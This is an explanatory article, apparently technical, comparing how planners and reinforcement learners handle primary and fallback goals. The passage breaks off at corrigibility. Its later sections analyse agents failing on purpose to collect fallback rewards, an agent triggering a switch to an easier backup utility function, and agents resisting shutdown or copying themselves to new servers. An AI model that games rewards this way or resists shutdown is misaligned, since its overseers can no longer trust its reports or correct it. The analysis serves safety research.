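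Planners have since become faster. *FONDANT* (2026) compares a new planner, also called FONDANT, with BeSyftP, an earlier tool by the same three researchers. On the 34 test problems that both solved, FONDANT took at most 0.8 seconds per problem, while BeSyftP took up to 1,002 seconds. BeSyftP was faster on seven small problems, though. FONDANT also solved 12 problems that BeSyftP did not.

The definition of best effort leaves many choices open. Suppose the robot has time to try only one of two doors, with a different person behind each. Each choice succeeds in some cases where the other fails, so neither dominates and both are best-effort. This is true even if the first person answers nine times in ten and the second once in a million. Aminof and colleagues note that a designer can settle such cases by adding assumptions about the environment, for example that the second door never opens.

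In a losing history, a best-effort strategy may do anything. An agent that does its best towards a single goal therefore still needs a fallback, as does a planner that gives up at a penalty.

### Securing one goal while keeping harder ones open

*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) combines best effort with a ladder of goals in which any run that achieves a higher goal also achieves every lower one. The delivery robot's higher goal could be to deliver the parcel, and its lower goal to end the run with the parcel delivered or the robot back at base.

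At every step, an adaptive strategy finds the highest goal that the agent can guarantee and commits to it. Among the actions that preserve this guarantee, it picks one that keeps the highest possible further goal within reach, in case the environment cooperates. If the agent can't guarantee any goal, it works towards the highest one that is still possible.

The delivery robot can guarantee its lower goal as long as it has enough charge to get home. It can therefore drive to the room and keep trying the door until it has just enough charge left to return. But if every route to the room passes a staircase that the robot might fall down, it stays at base, however small the risk, because it could no longer guarantee the lower goal if it left.

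De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the method with a cleaning robot in a circular building. The robot starts in Office A and can move freely between four offices, but it must pass through security gates to reach two laboratories. The gates are open at the start, and the building manager may close them at any time. The lowest goal is to clean Office D. The middle goal is to clean Lab II as well, and the highest is to clean Lab II before Office D.

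At first, the robot can guarantee only the lowest goal. If it went through the gates, the manager might close them and lock it in before it had cleaned Office D. Under an adaptive strategy, the robot therefore goes through the offices to Office D and cleans it. If the gates are open when it finishes, it can guarantee the middle goal, and it goes on to clean Lab II.

The robot gives up the highest goal, which it might have achieved with the manager's cooperation, by cleaning Office D first. An adaptive strategy always prefers a more ambitious goal it can guarantee to a more ambitious goal it might achieve, even if the gates close only once in a thousand years.

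Best effort towards only one of these goals isn't enough. A best-effort strategy for the lowest goal may clean Office D and then stay there with the gates open. A best-effort strategy for the middle goal may start with Lab II, end up behind closed gates and never clean Office D.

De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an adaptive strategy always exists, and that the cost of computing one is quadratic in the number of goals. Their algorithm first solves the problem for each goal separately. Then, for each pair of goals, it looks for a strategy that guarantees the lower one while keeping the higher one possible. An action qualifies if every reaction by the environment leaves the lower goal guaranteed and at least one reaction leads towards both. With n goals, this takes

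$$n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

computations, which is 6 for three goals and 55 for ten. They are independent, so a designer with enough processors can run them in parallel. While the robot is moving, its program only has to check which goals it can currently guarantee and which are still possible, and then look up the corresponding action.

Each computation can still take doubly exponential time in the length of the goals. De Giacomo and colleagues report no experiments with ladders, and FONDANT's run times are for one goal at a time, so only theory supports the claim that extra goals add little computation.

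Pairs are sufficient only because the goals are nested. Ten unrelated goals form 1,024 possible sets, and the agent may be able to guarantee some sets but not others. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) describes a method that computes all the achievable sets at once, up to a hundred times faster than checking them one by one. The method does not yet let an agent switch to a larger set if the environment turns out to be less hostile than assumed. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) covers this case by comparing a strategy that secures the most valuable set of goals in advance with one that also exploits what the environment does during the run. The second strategy always does at least as well.

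### When conditions improve

An agent that steps down to a lesser goal and one that keeps every goal open can behave the same way until conditions get worse and then improve. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer had used multi-tier planning. In the top tier's model, the gates stay open, and the goal is to clean both Office D and Lab II. In the bottom tier's model, the gates may close, and the goal is to clean only Office D. The robot again goes to Office D first, because if it started with the lab, it might get locked in there and be unable to clean Office D.

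Suppose the gates close while the robot is on its way and reopen before it finishes cleaning Office D. Under multi-tier planning, the closed gates contradict the top model, so the robot drops to a lower tier. It cleans Office D and stops, even though the way to Lab II is open again. Under an adaptive strategy, the robot keeps Lab II as a possibility throughout. Since the gates are open when it finishes Office D, it can guarantee the middle goal and goes on to clean the lab.

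Ciolek and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot move back up, for example after somebody has repaired a temporary fault. It can't move sideways either. If two tiers rest on different assumptions and both could explain what happened, the robot has to guess between them. If the guess turns out to be wrong, the robot can only move further down.

However, stepping down treats a surprise as evidence about the world, while an adaptive strategy does not. When the corridor robot fails to advance, multi-tier planning sends it for servicing. An adaptive strategy that used the bottom model from the start would already allow for the failed step, so the robot would keep heading for the far end as long as it could still get back to base. Continuing is the better response to a patch of slippery floor, but a poor one to a failing motor.

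The adaptive method uses a single model of the environment. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest extending it to several models, so that the agent would aim lower when the environment is less predictable. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) had already shown how to use several models for best-effort strategies, even when their assumptions contradict each other.

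### Finishing as much of the task as possible

If the designer knows the probabilities, the planner can rank plans by their chance of success and fall back on partial completion. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) considers a robot that has to check every office in a building. Closed doors may make this impossible, but the robot's owner still wants it to check as many offices as it can.

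Their planner first maximises the probability of completing the whole task. It breaks ties by maximising expected progress, and any remaining ties by minimising expected cost. Minimising cost alone could again favour a policy that fails at low cost, and maximising progress alone could favour one that reliably gets close to finishing but never does.

To measure progress, the planner translates the task into an automaton, which is a diagram of the stages of the task and the events that lead from one stage to another. A finished task has distance 0. For any other stage q from which the task can still be finished, the distance is:

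$$d(q) = \min_{q'} \left[ d(q') + \frac{1}{n(q,q')} \right]$$

Here q′ is a possible next stage, and n(q,q′) is the number of combinations of events that lead from q to q′. Lacerda and colleagues assume that a step is easier if more combinations lead to it. If no path leads to completion, the distance is the total number of stages. Progress is the reduction in distance, counted only for steps that cannot be undone within the task.

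This measure can differ from what the designer intends. For a round of five offices in any order, the distance starts at 1, falls to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 after the first four offices, and reaches 0 after the last. Checking the first office therefore counts as half of all the progress. Suppose the full round is impossible, and the robot can either check one office for certain or take an even chance of checking four offices or none. The certain plan scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0.47, even though the gamble checks two offices on average.

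The planner counts costs until no further progress is possible, whereas the criterion of Trevizan and colleagues stops counting earlier, when success becomes impossible. The later stopping point matters because a robot facing one closed door can still do useful work in the other offices.

Once a closed door has ruled out the full round, every policy has zero probability of completing it, so the robot chooses between policies by progress alone. Before that, progress only breaks ties. The robot prefers a plan that completes the round with probability 0.011 and otherwise checks one office to a plan that completes it with probability 0.010 and otherwise checks four. The fallback therefore has very little effect when the primary objective is unlikely but still possible.

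Partial completion is also a suitable fallback only when a partly finished task is useful. Checking four offices is better than checking none, but carrying a parcel four-fifths of the way to a room does not help the person waiting for it.

This ranking reverses the priority in the ladders without probabilities, where the agent may pursue a higher goal only in ways that keep the fallback safe. Suppose the corridor robot reaches the far end 99% of the time if it runs, and breaks the other 1%. If it walks, it arrives 98% of the time and otherwise returns safely to base. Multi-tier planning makes it walk, and would do so even if walking succeeded only half the time. A planner that puts the probability of success first makes it run, however small the gain in that probability. Neither planner lets the designer specify how large a gain would justify a small risk to the fallback.

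## Weights, thresholds and strict ranking

A designer can specify that trade-off directly by giving each objective a weight. This is the most common of four ways to set priorities in a learning agent. Unlike a planner, a learning agent has to estimate from experience how well each action serves each objective.

| Method | What the designer specifies | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
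| Weighted sum | A weight for each objective | A delivery counts 20 times as much as a return to base |
| Constraint | A minimum level for one objective, while the agent maximises another | Get home in at least 95% of runs, and deliver as often as that allows |
| Threshold | An order, and a level for each objective but the last above which further gains count for nothing | Deliver in 5% of runs; beyond that, only getting home matters |
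| Strict ranking with tolerance | An order, and how far an option may fall short of the best and still tie | Deliver as often as possible, give or take one percentage point, then get home |

If no policy can reach the required level, a problem with a constraint has no solution, whereas an agent with a threshold gets as close to that level as it can. A threshold is an absolute level, while a tolerance is relative to the best the agent could do. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes under a threshold, but under a tolerance may take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible trip.

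### How large a weight has to be

Suppose the robot can either attempt a delivery, which is worth 1 and succeeds with probability p, or secure a fallback worth f for certain. If the weights are w_P for the primary objective and w_F for the fallback, the attempt scores w_P·p on average and the fallback scores w_F·f. The robot attempts the delivery only if

$$\frac{w_P}{w_F} > \frac{f}{p}$$

With f = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the weight on the delivery must be more than 10 times the weight on the fallback. If the fallback is available at once and the delivery is 100 steps away, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of a successful delivery to 0.37 times its undiscounted value, and the delivery's weight must be more than 27 times the fallback's.

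This condition assumes that a failed attempt also costs the robot its fallback. If a robot that fails still gets home with probability s, and then earns the fallback, the condition becomes

$$\frac{w_P}{w_F} > \frac{f\,[1-(1-p)s]}{p}$$

For s = 0.9 the ratio only has to exceed about 1.1, and for s = 1 only 0.1. Making the fallback available after a failed attempt can therefore have as much effect as increasing the weight ten- or a hundredfold.

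A learning agent also has to estimate p, and one that has never succeeded estimates it as 0. Any finite weight times zero is zero, so the agent chooses the fallback whether the ratio is 10 or 10 million. After the first success, a very large weight magnifies errors in the estimate. With a ratio of 10,000, overestimating p by 0.001 adds 10 to the score of an attempt, while the fallback scores 0.1.

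Weights also rule out some compromises. Suppose one route scores 1 on speed and 0 on safety, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third route always scores 0.4, and one of the other two scores at least 0.5. No choice of weights makes the robot take the third route, even if its owner would prefer it to the other two.

### Constraints

With a constraint, the designer does not have to choose a weight. Learning algorithms often enforce the constraint with an automatically adjusted weight called a Lagrange multiplier, which increases while the agent is below the required level and decreases once the agent exceeds it. Some methods tune the weight of a novelty bonus in a similar way.

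If the agent can't reach the required level, the multiplier rises without limit, and eventually nothing else affects the agent's choices. Before the first success, the multiplier has no effect however large it grows, because it multiplies an estimate of zero.

Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer can find out how many ranked constraints are compatible by solving the problem with the top constraint alone, then with the top two, and so on until no policy satisfies them all. This requires solving up to one full training problem per objective.

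Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for ranking objectives when the designer doesn't know what level of performance is attainable. For example, a designer may want a policy that is as safe as possible without knowing how safe a policy can be. The paper's algorithms need only the order of the objectives and a tolerance.

### Lexicographic Q-learning

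The simplest of these algorithms extends ordinary Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. For the delivery robot, with delivery first and the fallback second, it works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective.
2. In each state, it finds the action with the highest Q-value for delivery and discards every action that falls short of it by more than the tolerance τ.
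3. Among the remaining actions, it finds the one with the highest Q-value for the fallback and again discards those that fall short by more than τ.
4. It picks at random from what is left. Occasionally it picks from all actions instead, in order to explore.
5. It observes the new state and a reward for each objective, and corrects both tables.

The correction for objective i is

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\right]$$

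Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction; r_i is the reward for objective i; and s′ is the new state. The set Δ_i(s′) contains only the actions that pass the filters for every objective above i. For delivery, it contains all actions. For the fallback, the restriction keeps the estimates realistic, because the agent will not be free to pursue the fallback later at the expense of delivery.

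Skalse and colleagues proved that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, which maximises the first objective and, among all policies that do so, maximises the second, and so on. The theorem has five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to end the episode.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly.
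- The tolerance is positive but smaller than every gap between the true Q-values of two actions in the same state:

$$0 < \tau < \min_{i,\,s,\,a \neq a'} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a') \right|$$

Taken literally, the last condition excludes exact ties, so only one action would survive the first filter and the fallback would never affect the choice. The proof still works if the minimum covers only nonzero gaps, and the theorem is useful under that reading. The tolerance lets equally good actions tie when their estimates still differ slightly, and the condition prevents it from also treating unequal actions as tied.

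A designer usually can't check this condition before training, because the gaps depend on Q-values the agent hasn't learned yet. Skalse and colleagues therefore also proved a bound for any tolerance. In the long run, the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the first two objectives compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. They showed that no smaller bound is possible for a single objective, using a problem with one state and two actions whose rewards are τ and 0. The two actions count as tied, so the agent may lose τ at every step. No such guarantee holds for the third objective or any below it.

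### A tolerance larger than the goal

Sparse rewards make the gaps between actions very small. Suppose the room is 100 steps away, the robot succeeds with probability 0.01 at best, and the discount factor is 0.99. The delivery is then worth

$$0.01 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.0037$$

Every action's Q-value for delivery lies between 0 and 0.0037. A tolerance of 0.01 is small compared with a reward of 1, but it is nearly three times the top of that range. All actions therefore tie and the fallback decides, even if the robot has learned the values perfectly.

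With these numbers, the general bound τ/(1 − γ) is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the full reward for a delivery, so it is too loose to be reassuring.

The robot can lose that much. Suppose it is at the open door and one more step earns the reward of 1. Stepping forward has a Q-value of 1, and waiting has a Q-value of 0.99, because the robot could still step forward afterwards. The gap of 0.01 is within the tolerance, so if the fallback rewards saving battery, the robot waits. It faces the same comparison at every later time step and never delivers the parcel.

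Waiting for one step always reduces the goal's current value by a fraction 1 − γ. For the robot 100 steps away, the loss is about 0.000037, and the tolerance must be smaller than that to stop it from waiting. If the robot estimated the values of waiting and not waiting by averaging separate trial runs, it would need about 8 million runs of each before the difference was twice its standard error. Q-learning needs fewer because it combines information across states, but its estimates must still converge to within a tiny margin.

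Skalse and colleagues suggest a proportional tolerance for designers who don't know the scale of the reward. With a tolerance of 10% of the best Q-value, the distant robot would rank a route worth 0.0037 above one worth 0.0030. But waiting one step reduces the goal's value by only 1% at any distance, so the robot would still treat waiting and driving on as tied. A proportion below 1 − γ prevents this, though small losses still add up. A robot that gives up 0.9% of its remaining chance at each of 100 steps ends up with about 40% of the chance it started with.

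The tolerance can also shrink during training, but it has to shrink more slowly than the errors in the estimates. Otherwise the agent starts to treat equally good actions as different because of the remaining errors.

In one experiment by Skalse and colleagues, a simulated car had to cross a busy junction, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching the destination. None of the algorithms tested had notably fewer collisions than a car that acted at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. That description fits a robot that learns to return to base when it can't deliver its parcel, but it is less apt for a car that learns to reach its destination while crashing about as often as before.

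In a large grid with unsafe squares, a neural-network version of lexicographic Q-learning was the safest method tested, but it never earned any reward for reaching the goal, its second-ranked objective.

### A maze where thresholds fail

Thresholded Q-learning replaces the tolerance with a fixed level. Tercan and Prabhu found that it fails in a common type of task, in which the primary objective is to reach a goal and the secondary objective concerns the route.

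In a small maze, an agent earns a reward R for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere. Its second objective is to avoid penalty tiles. The short route crosses one, while a safe detour takes four moves. A sensible agent would take the detour, since it still reaches the goal.

Suppose the threshold is R. With discounting, only a move into the goal has a Q-value of R, and every earlier move has a lower one. The agent therefore treats the primary objective as unsatisfied almost everywhere, takes the shortest route and ignores the penalties. Without discounting, every move has a Q-value of R, because the agent could still reach the goal afterwards. Every move then meets the threshold, so the agent has no reason to go to the goal and can avoid all penalties by standing still.

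A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem, and neither does a tolerance. At the start, the first move of the detour leaves the agent three moves from the goal by the quickest route, with a value of γ³R. Bumping into the outer wall leaves it where it was, two moves away, with a value of γ²R. Any threshold or tolerance that allows the detour also allows the bump. Neither move incurs a penalty, so the agent may take the detour or stay at the wall forever, depending on how it breaks ties.

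Tercan and Prabhu's result applies to thresholds and tolerances that are the same in every state. A designer could vary them with the distance to the goal, but would need to know most of the values the agent is supposed to learn. The method can work when the second objective, such as minimising the time taken, also pushes the agent to finish, because standing still is then no longer attractive.

### Changing the policy without losing ground

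Tercan and Prabhu's remedy avoids comparing Q-values by using policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy network's parameters directly. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective fastest.

Their algorithm follows the gradient of the top objective until its value over a whole episode reaches the threshold. It then turns to the next objective, but first adjusts that objective's gradient so that the step does not undo earlier gains. If a is the gradient of a satisfied objective, the step x has to satisfy

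$$\frac{a \cdot x}{\|a\|\,\|x\|} \geq \sin \Delta$$

This describes a cone around a, and the algorithm projects the new gradient onto it. With Δ = 0, the step only has to avoid pointing against a. That would be enough for infinitely small steps, but a finite step at right angles to a can still lower the satisfied objective if that objective curves downwards. A larger Δ protects the satisfied objective better but leaves less room to improve the next one.

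The tests used two mazes, with ten training runs in each that differed only in random seed. When avoiding penalty tiles came first and saving time second, 7 of the 10 runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal came first and avoiding penalties second, 4 of 10 did. This improves on thresholded Q-learning, which fails in both settings, but most runs that put reaching the goal first still failed in a very small maze.

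In this algorithm, a primary goal that the agent has never reached keeps it from training on the fallback. Before the first success, the primary objective is below its threshold, so the agent follows that objective's gradient. Every episode has returned zero, so the basic policy gradient method used with it computes a gradient of zero, and the policy doesn't change. With the same record, lexicographic Q-learning chooses actions by the fallback, because all actions tie at zero on the primary objective.

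*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the thresholds. To improve a lower-ranked objective, its algorithm takes that objective's gradient and looks for the closest step that does not point against the gradient of any higher-ranked one. A gradient of zero rules out no step, so the agent can learn the fallback while the primary goal is unreached. At each update, the algorithm also picks a random number N and considers only the top N objectives, so that each objective is regularly the one it tries to improve.

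They compared it with Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm and with a policy gradient method from Skalse and colleagues. In the simplest test, an agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million steps, the average penalty over ten seeds for entering the obstacle was 0 for the new algorithm, 19 for Tercan and Prabhu's and 20 for Skalse and colleagues'. The two older methods scored higher on reaching the goal, at 714 and 740 compared with 427, because they took the forbidden route. Without the random choice of N, the new algorithm also entered the obstacle.

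Qiu and colleagues say the older methods failed partly because thresholds and other settings are hard to choose, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference. The goal reward in these tests also depended on the distance to the goal, which gave the agent a signal at every step. The results show that the algorithm can keep objectives in order, but not that it can find a goal when the reward is sparse.

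On a simulated humanoid, the ranking was staying upright, then moving forward, then saving energy. Over five seeds, the new algorithm scored 108 for moving forward, compared with 62 for a standard weighted sum. It scored slightly lower on the top objective, staying upright, at 543 compared with 571. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of N, which means that only part of the training goes to each objective. The total scores were almost equal, at 624 for the new algorithm and 620 for the weighted sum.

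### Curved trade-offs

Some designers keep a single score but replace the weighted sum with a curve, so an objective's weight depends on how well the agent is already doing on it. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, describe a function that penalises losses exponentially and gives diminishing returns to gains. In the toy problem BreakableBottles, an agent with this function learned faster than one that had to meet a safety threshold before it could work on performance. Smith and colleagues warn that designers must still put the objectives on comparable scales, and that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious curve might never act.

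El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, let designers write priorities as logical formulas. Each objective has a fulfilment between 0 and 1, which is its Q-value multiplied by 1 − γ. To require several objectives together, the designer joins them with "and", which computes a power mean:

$$\mu_p(f_1,\dots,f_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

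The exponent p (not a probability here) is at most zero for "and". At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls it approaches the minimum. The agent therefore gains most by improving its worst objective. If two objectives have a power mean of 0.9 with p = −2, neither can be below about 0.82. (El Mabsout and colleagues print 0.38, but their formula gives 0.82.) To give one objective priority, the designer adds an offset to the fulfilment of the other, which makes the other less urgent until the first catches up.

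With this method, an agent learned the benchmark task of landing a simulated spacecraft in 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for the next-best algorithm. For a one-legged hopping robot, it needed 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600. When El Mabsout and colleagues trained the hopper with its usual weighted reward instead, it often stood still and collected about 1,000 points for not falling over. The logical formula gave this behaviour a fulfilment of almost zero because it also required movement. They acknowledge that their algorithm starts faster than its rivals but ends with lower performance.

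"And" works poorly when the agent never reaches the primary goal, because a fulfilment of 0 for one objective makes the whole formula 0, however well the agent does on the fallback. An offset on the fallback doesn't change this. The designer could use "or" instead, which gives more weight to whichever objective is already better fulfilled. An agent with a fulfilment of 0 for delivery and 0.1 for returning to base would then get a positive score, but it would gain most by getting better at returning to base.

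Fulfilment may be low even when the agent succeeds, because it includes the factor 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, a single reward of 1 received immediately gives a fulfilment of only 0.01, and a delivery 100 steps away with a 1% chance of success gives 0.000037. The designer would have to keep giving the reward after the delivery for the goal to count as fulfilled.

### Targets within the attainable range

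An agent can avoid impossible targets if it first works out what is attainable. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise an objective, applies this approach to planners. The designer sets a target, called an aspiration, for the expected total of some quantity. If that quantity is 1 when the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, the target is the probability of reaching the goal.

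For each state, the planner computes the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy can achieve. It does the same for each action, and if the target falls outside an action's range, it adjusts the target for that action to fit. It then picks one action whose adjusted target is no higher than the original and one whose adjusted target is no lower, and chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that make the average of the two adjusted targets equal the original. Once it sees the next state, it sets the new target at the same relative position in that state's range as the adjusted target had in the chosen action's range.

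Suppose the delivery robot's target is a goal probability of 0.05, and the door is open one day in ten. Driving to the room allows any goal probability from 0 to 0.1, so the target is halfway up the range. If the robot finds the door locked, the range shrinks to 0 and so does the target. Every action now meets the target, so the robot can choose by other criteria, such as getting home with the parcel, without needing a separate rule for giving up.

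If the door is open, the range is 0 to 1 and the target becomes 0.5. The robot has to match this target exactly, so it deliberately fails to deliver half the time. The project also allows a target interval. If the interval extends to the top of the range, the robot can deliver every time but doesn't have to.

SatisfIA's proof that the agent meets its target requires a correct model of the world and a feasible starting target. If a designer asks for a goal probability of 0.5 when the maximum is 0.1, the target has to be lowered. Lowering it only to 0.1 would force the agent to maximise goal probability, whatever else that sacrifices, because no policy with a lower probability would meet the target. The designer has to set the target below the maximum to leave the agent any freedom.

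### Tiny gains at the top of a strict ranking

In a strict ranking, lower objectives hardly ever affect the choice, because under uncertainty almost every action changes the probability of achieving the top objective at least slightly. This is why a planner chose plan B over plan A at 100 times the cost, and better learning algorithms cannot remove the difficulty.

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for moral theories in which one kind of reason outranks any amount of another. Many people think, for instance, that nobody should sacrifice a life for trivial pleasures, however many people would enjoy them. Jackson and Smith raised this problem in 2006. Huemer argued in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that such theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, becoming absurdly demanding or producing paradoxes.

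All three outcomes can arise for a robot that ranks never injuring a person above delivering parcels. If the rule applies only when an injury is certain, it almost never applies. If it applies to any probability of injury, the robot can't leave its base. A designer might therefore have the robot ignore risks below 0.001. Suppose two shortcuts each carry a risk of 0.0006. The robot may take either one, but not both, because the combined risk is about 0.0012.

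A tolerance in lexicographic Q-learning works like this cutoff. Each action may fall slightly short on the top objective, and these losses can add up to at most τ/(1 − γ).

One reply is to apply the cutoff to whole plans instead of single actions. A robot that evaluates its route as a whole would take at most one of the shortcuts. Skalse and colleagues define the tolerance for whole policies, although their Q-learning algorithm applies it to one action at a time. The total risk then depends on what counts as a plan. If the robot plans each day separately and takes one shortcut a day, its risk of injuring somebody over a year is about 20%.

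Some philosophers defend strict priorities. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that they can give satisfactory guidance under risk, using neglected tools from decision theory. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that critics have conflated several kinds of theory, and presents formal results that distinguish them. These replies defend the consistency of some strict rankings, but a designer still has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

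A designer can instead apply the strict order to outcomes but not to probabilities, as GUBS does. The designer then has to assign a numerical value to a delivery, which is the judgement that strict ranking was meant to avoid.

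## When a fallback rewards failing

If the delivery robot can still earn a reward for returning to base after a failed delivery, it risks less by attempting one. But the reward also gives it less reason to avoid failure, and if trying takes effort, its best option may be to fail on purpose.

### The price of an attempt

Suppose a delivery is worth 1, the fallback is worth f, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and making the attempt costs c in effort. A robot that tries earns 1 with probability p and f otherwise, minus c. A robot that fails on purpose, say by driving round the corner and coming straight back, earns f at almost no cost. Trying is better only if

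$$p + (1-p)f - c > f$$

which simplifies to

$$p(1-f) > c$$

A success adds only 1 − f to what the robot would have earned anyway, and it does so with probability p.

With p = 0.05 and f = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.035, so deliberate failure is optimal if the effort cost is above 0.035. If the cost is between 0.035 and 0.05, the fallback causes the deliberate failure, because the robot would try without it. If the cost is above 0.05, the attempt isn't worth making even without a fallback.

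| Chance of success | Highest effort cost worth paying, no fallback | With a fallback of 0.3 | With a fallback of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

A fallback of 0.3 lowers the limit by 30% whatever the chance of success. The problem is worst when success is rare, because an attempt takes the same effort however unlikely it is to succeed. The drive to the room uses the same battery charge whether the door is open nine days in ten or one day in a hundred.

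Discounting has a similar effect even if the designer doesn't penalize effort. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.3, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.335, compared with 0.3 for failing at once. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the attempt delays the reward by 11 steps or more, failing at once has the higher expected discounted reward.

A learning agent that has never succeeded estimates its probability of success, p, as zero, so no effort toward the primary goal seems worthwhile. It learns to reach the fallback with as little effort as possible and stops making the attempts that could correct its estimate.

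Failing on purpose is sometimes the right choice. If a parcel back at base really is worth 0.3 to the designer, and c is a real cost such as battery wear, then a robot facing an effort cost of 0.04 should go home. But an explicit option to give up would serve the designer better. A robot that has to fail before it can collect the fallback may do damage to fail, for example by jamming the door. It also leaves a record of failures that looks like evidence that the room was locked.

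The behaviour is a mistake if the designer has set the fallback reward higher than the fallback is worth, or if the cost of trying matters only to the agent. Lowering the fallback reward helps. For c = 0.04 and p = 0.05, the robot tries whenever f is below 0.2.

The designer could instead reward the fallback only after a genuine attempt, such as one in which the robot reached the door. The robot then gets nothing for not trying, so with f = 0.3 it does better by trying as long as the effort subtracts less than 0.335 from its reward. But the robot now gets 0.3 for whatever the designer accepts as an attempt, and it may learn to drive to the door and not knock. Rewarding a language model for admitting failure creates the same incentive.

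### Planners that wait for a failure

A planner that uses no probabilities may plan to fail even when trying carries no penalty. Many such planners assume fairness, meaning that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. Under this assumption, a planner can accept a plan that repeats a step until it works, but also one that repeats a step until it goes wrong.

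In *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, Camacho and McIlraith give an example in which block A is on block B and the goal is to have A on the table. The gripper sometimes fails to pick up a block and drops it on the table instead. The sensible plan picks A up and puts it on the table. Another plan picks A up, puts it back on B, and repeats this until the gripper drops it. Under the fairness assumption, both plans are guaranteed to reach the goal.

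Fairness is a reasonable assumption for only some actions. Camacho and McIlraith note that pressing a lift button repeatedly will eventually open the doors, but a lottery may never draw a particular number however often someone plays.

Ciolek and colleagues point out that a failure in multi-tier planning can lower the target, because a surprise moves the agent to an easier goal. For example, their corridor robot could keep stepping out of its base and back until a step failed to move it. The failure would put the robot in the bottom tier, where the goal is to be at base, unbroken. A planner that assumed fairness for every outcome would accept this as a plan that always succeeds.

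Camacho and McIlraith fix this by labeling each outcome as fair, meaning a plan may rely on it, or unfair. A plan must reach the goal in every run where the fair outcomes keep recurring, even if the unfair ones never happen. If the designer labels dropping a block as unfair, the plan that waits for a drop no longer qualifies, because the gripper might never drop the block. The plan that puts A on the table still qualifies, since it works whether or not the gripper slips.

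Ciolek and colleagues apply the repair by giving the planner two versions of each action. One version has the outcomes that the current tier's model allows, and the planner may assume that these recur. The other has the outcomes from all tiers, and the planner must prepare for each without relying on any of them to occur.

Camacho and McIlraith compared their planner with an ordinary one on 14 block-stacking problems. On 11 of them, the two planners' policies had the same average size, which Camacho and McIlraith take as a sign that the ordinary policies did not depend on failures in those problems. Their planner was slower, taking 37 seconds instead of 4 on the hardest problem. The labels also make the designer's assumptions explicit. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2022) call implicit fairness assumptions a critical limitation of several kinds of planner.

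The repair can also rule out the only available plan, as it does for the corridor robot that starts with a scratch. If the planner could rely on failures, it would have the robot walk back and forth until a step failed, then go home. That plan reaches the fallback, but only after a pointless delay.

Labels don't help with a planner that maximises expected reward. Such a planner includes the fallback in its expected reward, weighted by the probability of failure, so it fails on purpose whenever c is greater than p(1 − f).

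### A backup for a faulty goal

Some fallbacks are meant for cases where the designer specified the primary objective wrongly. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues for "fail-safe" measures on the grounds that avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right.

One such measure would be a backup utility function. The designer writes an ambitious main utility function and a more modest backup. The agent switches to the backup if the main function fails some test, for example because it is self-contradictory.

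The agent's incentives depend on how it values the switch to the backup function before it happens. If it judges every outcome by the main function, it usually expects to lose value by switching, so it has a reason to keep the main function from failing the test. If it judges outcomes after the switch by the backup function, it prefers whichever function it expects to give the higher score. A backup that is easy to satisfy then gives it a reason to make the main function fail.

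The designer can try to put the test out of the agent's reach, or adjust the numbers so that the agent gains nothing from either result. One objection is that the test catches only the faults the designer thought of, so a main function that is consistent but harmful would pass. A defender can reply, in the spirit of Gloor's argument, that the backup doesn't have to catch every fault to be worth having, but that holds only if the agent has no incentive to trigger the switch when the main function is sound.

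### Setting the reward for shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses these incentives for an agent with a shutdown button. It calls an agent corrigible if the agent cooperates when its programmers try to correct it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. *The shutdown problem* gives the example of a digital agent that copies itself to new servers.

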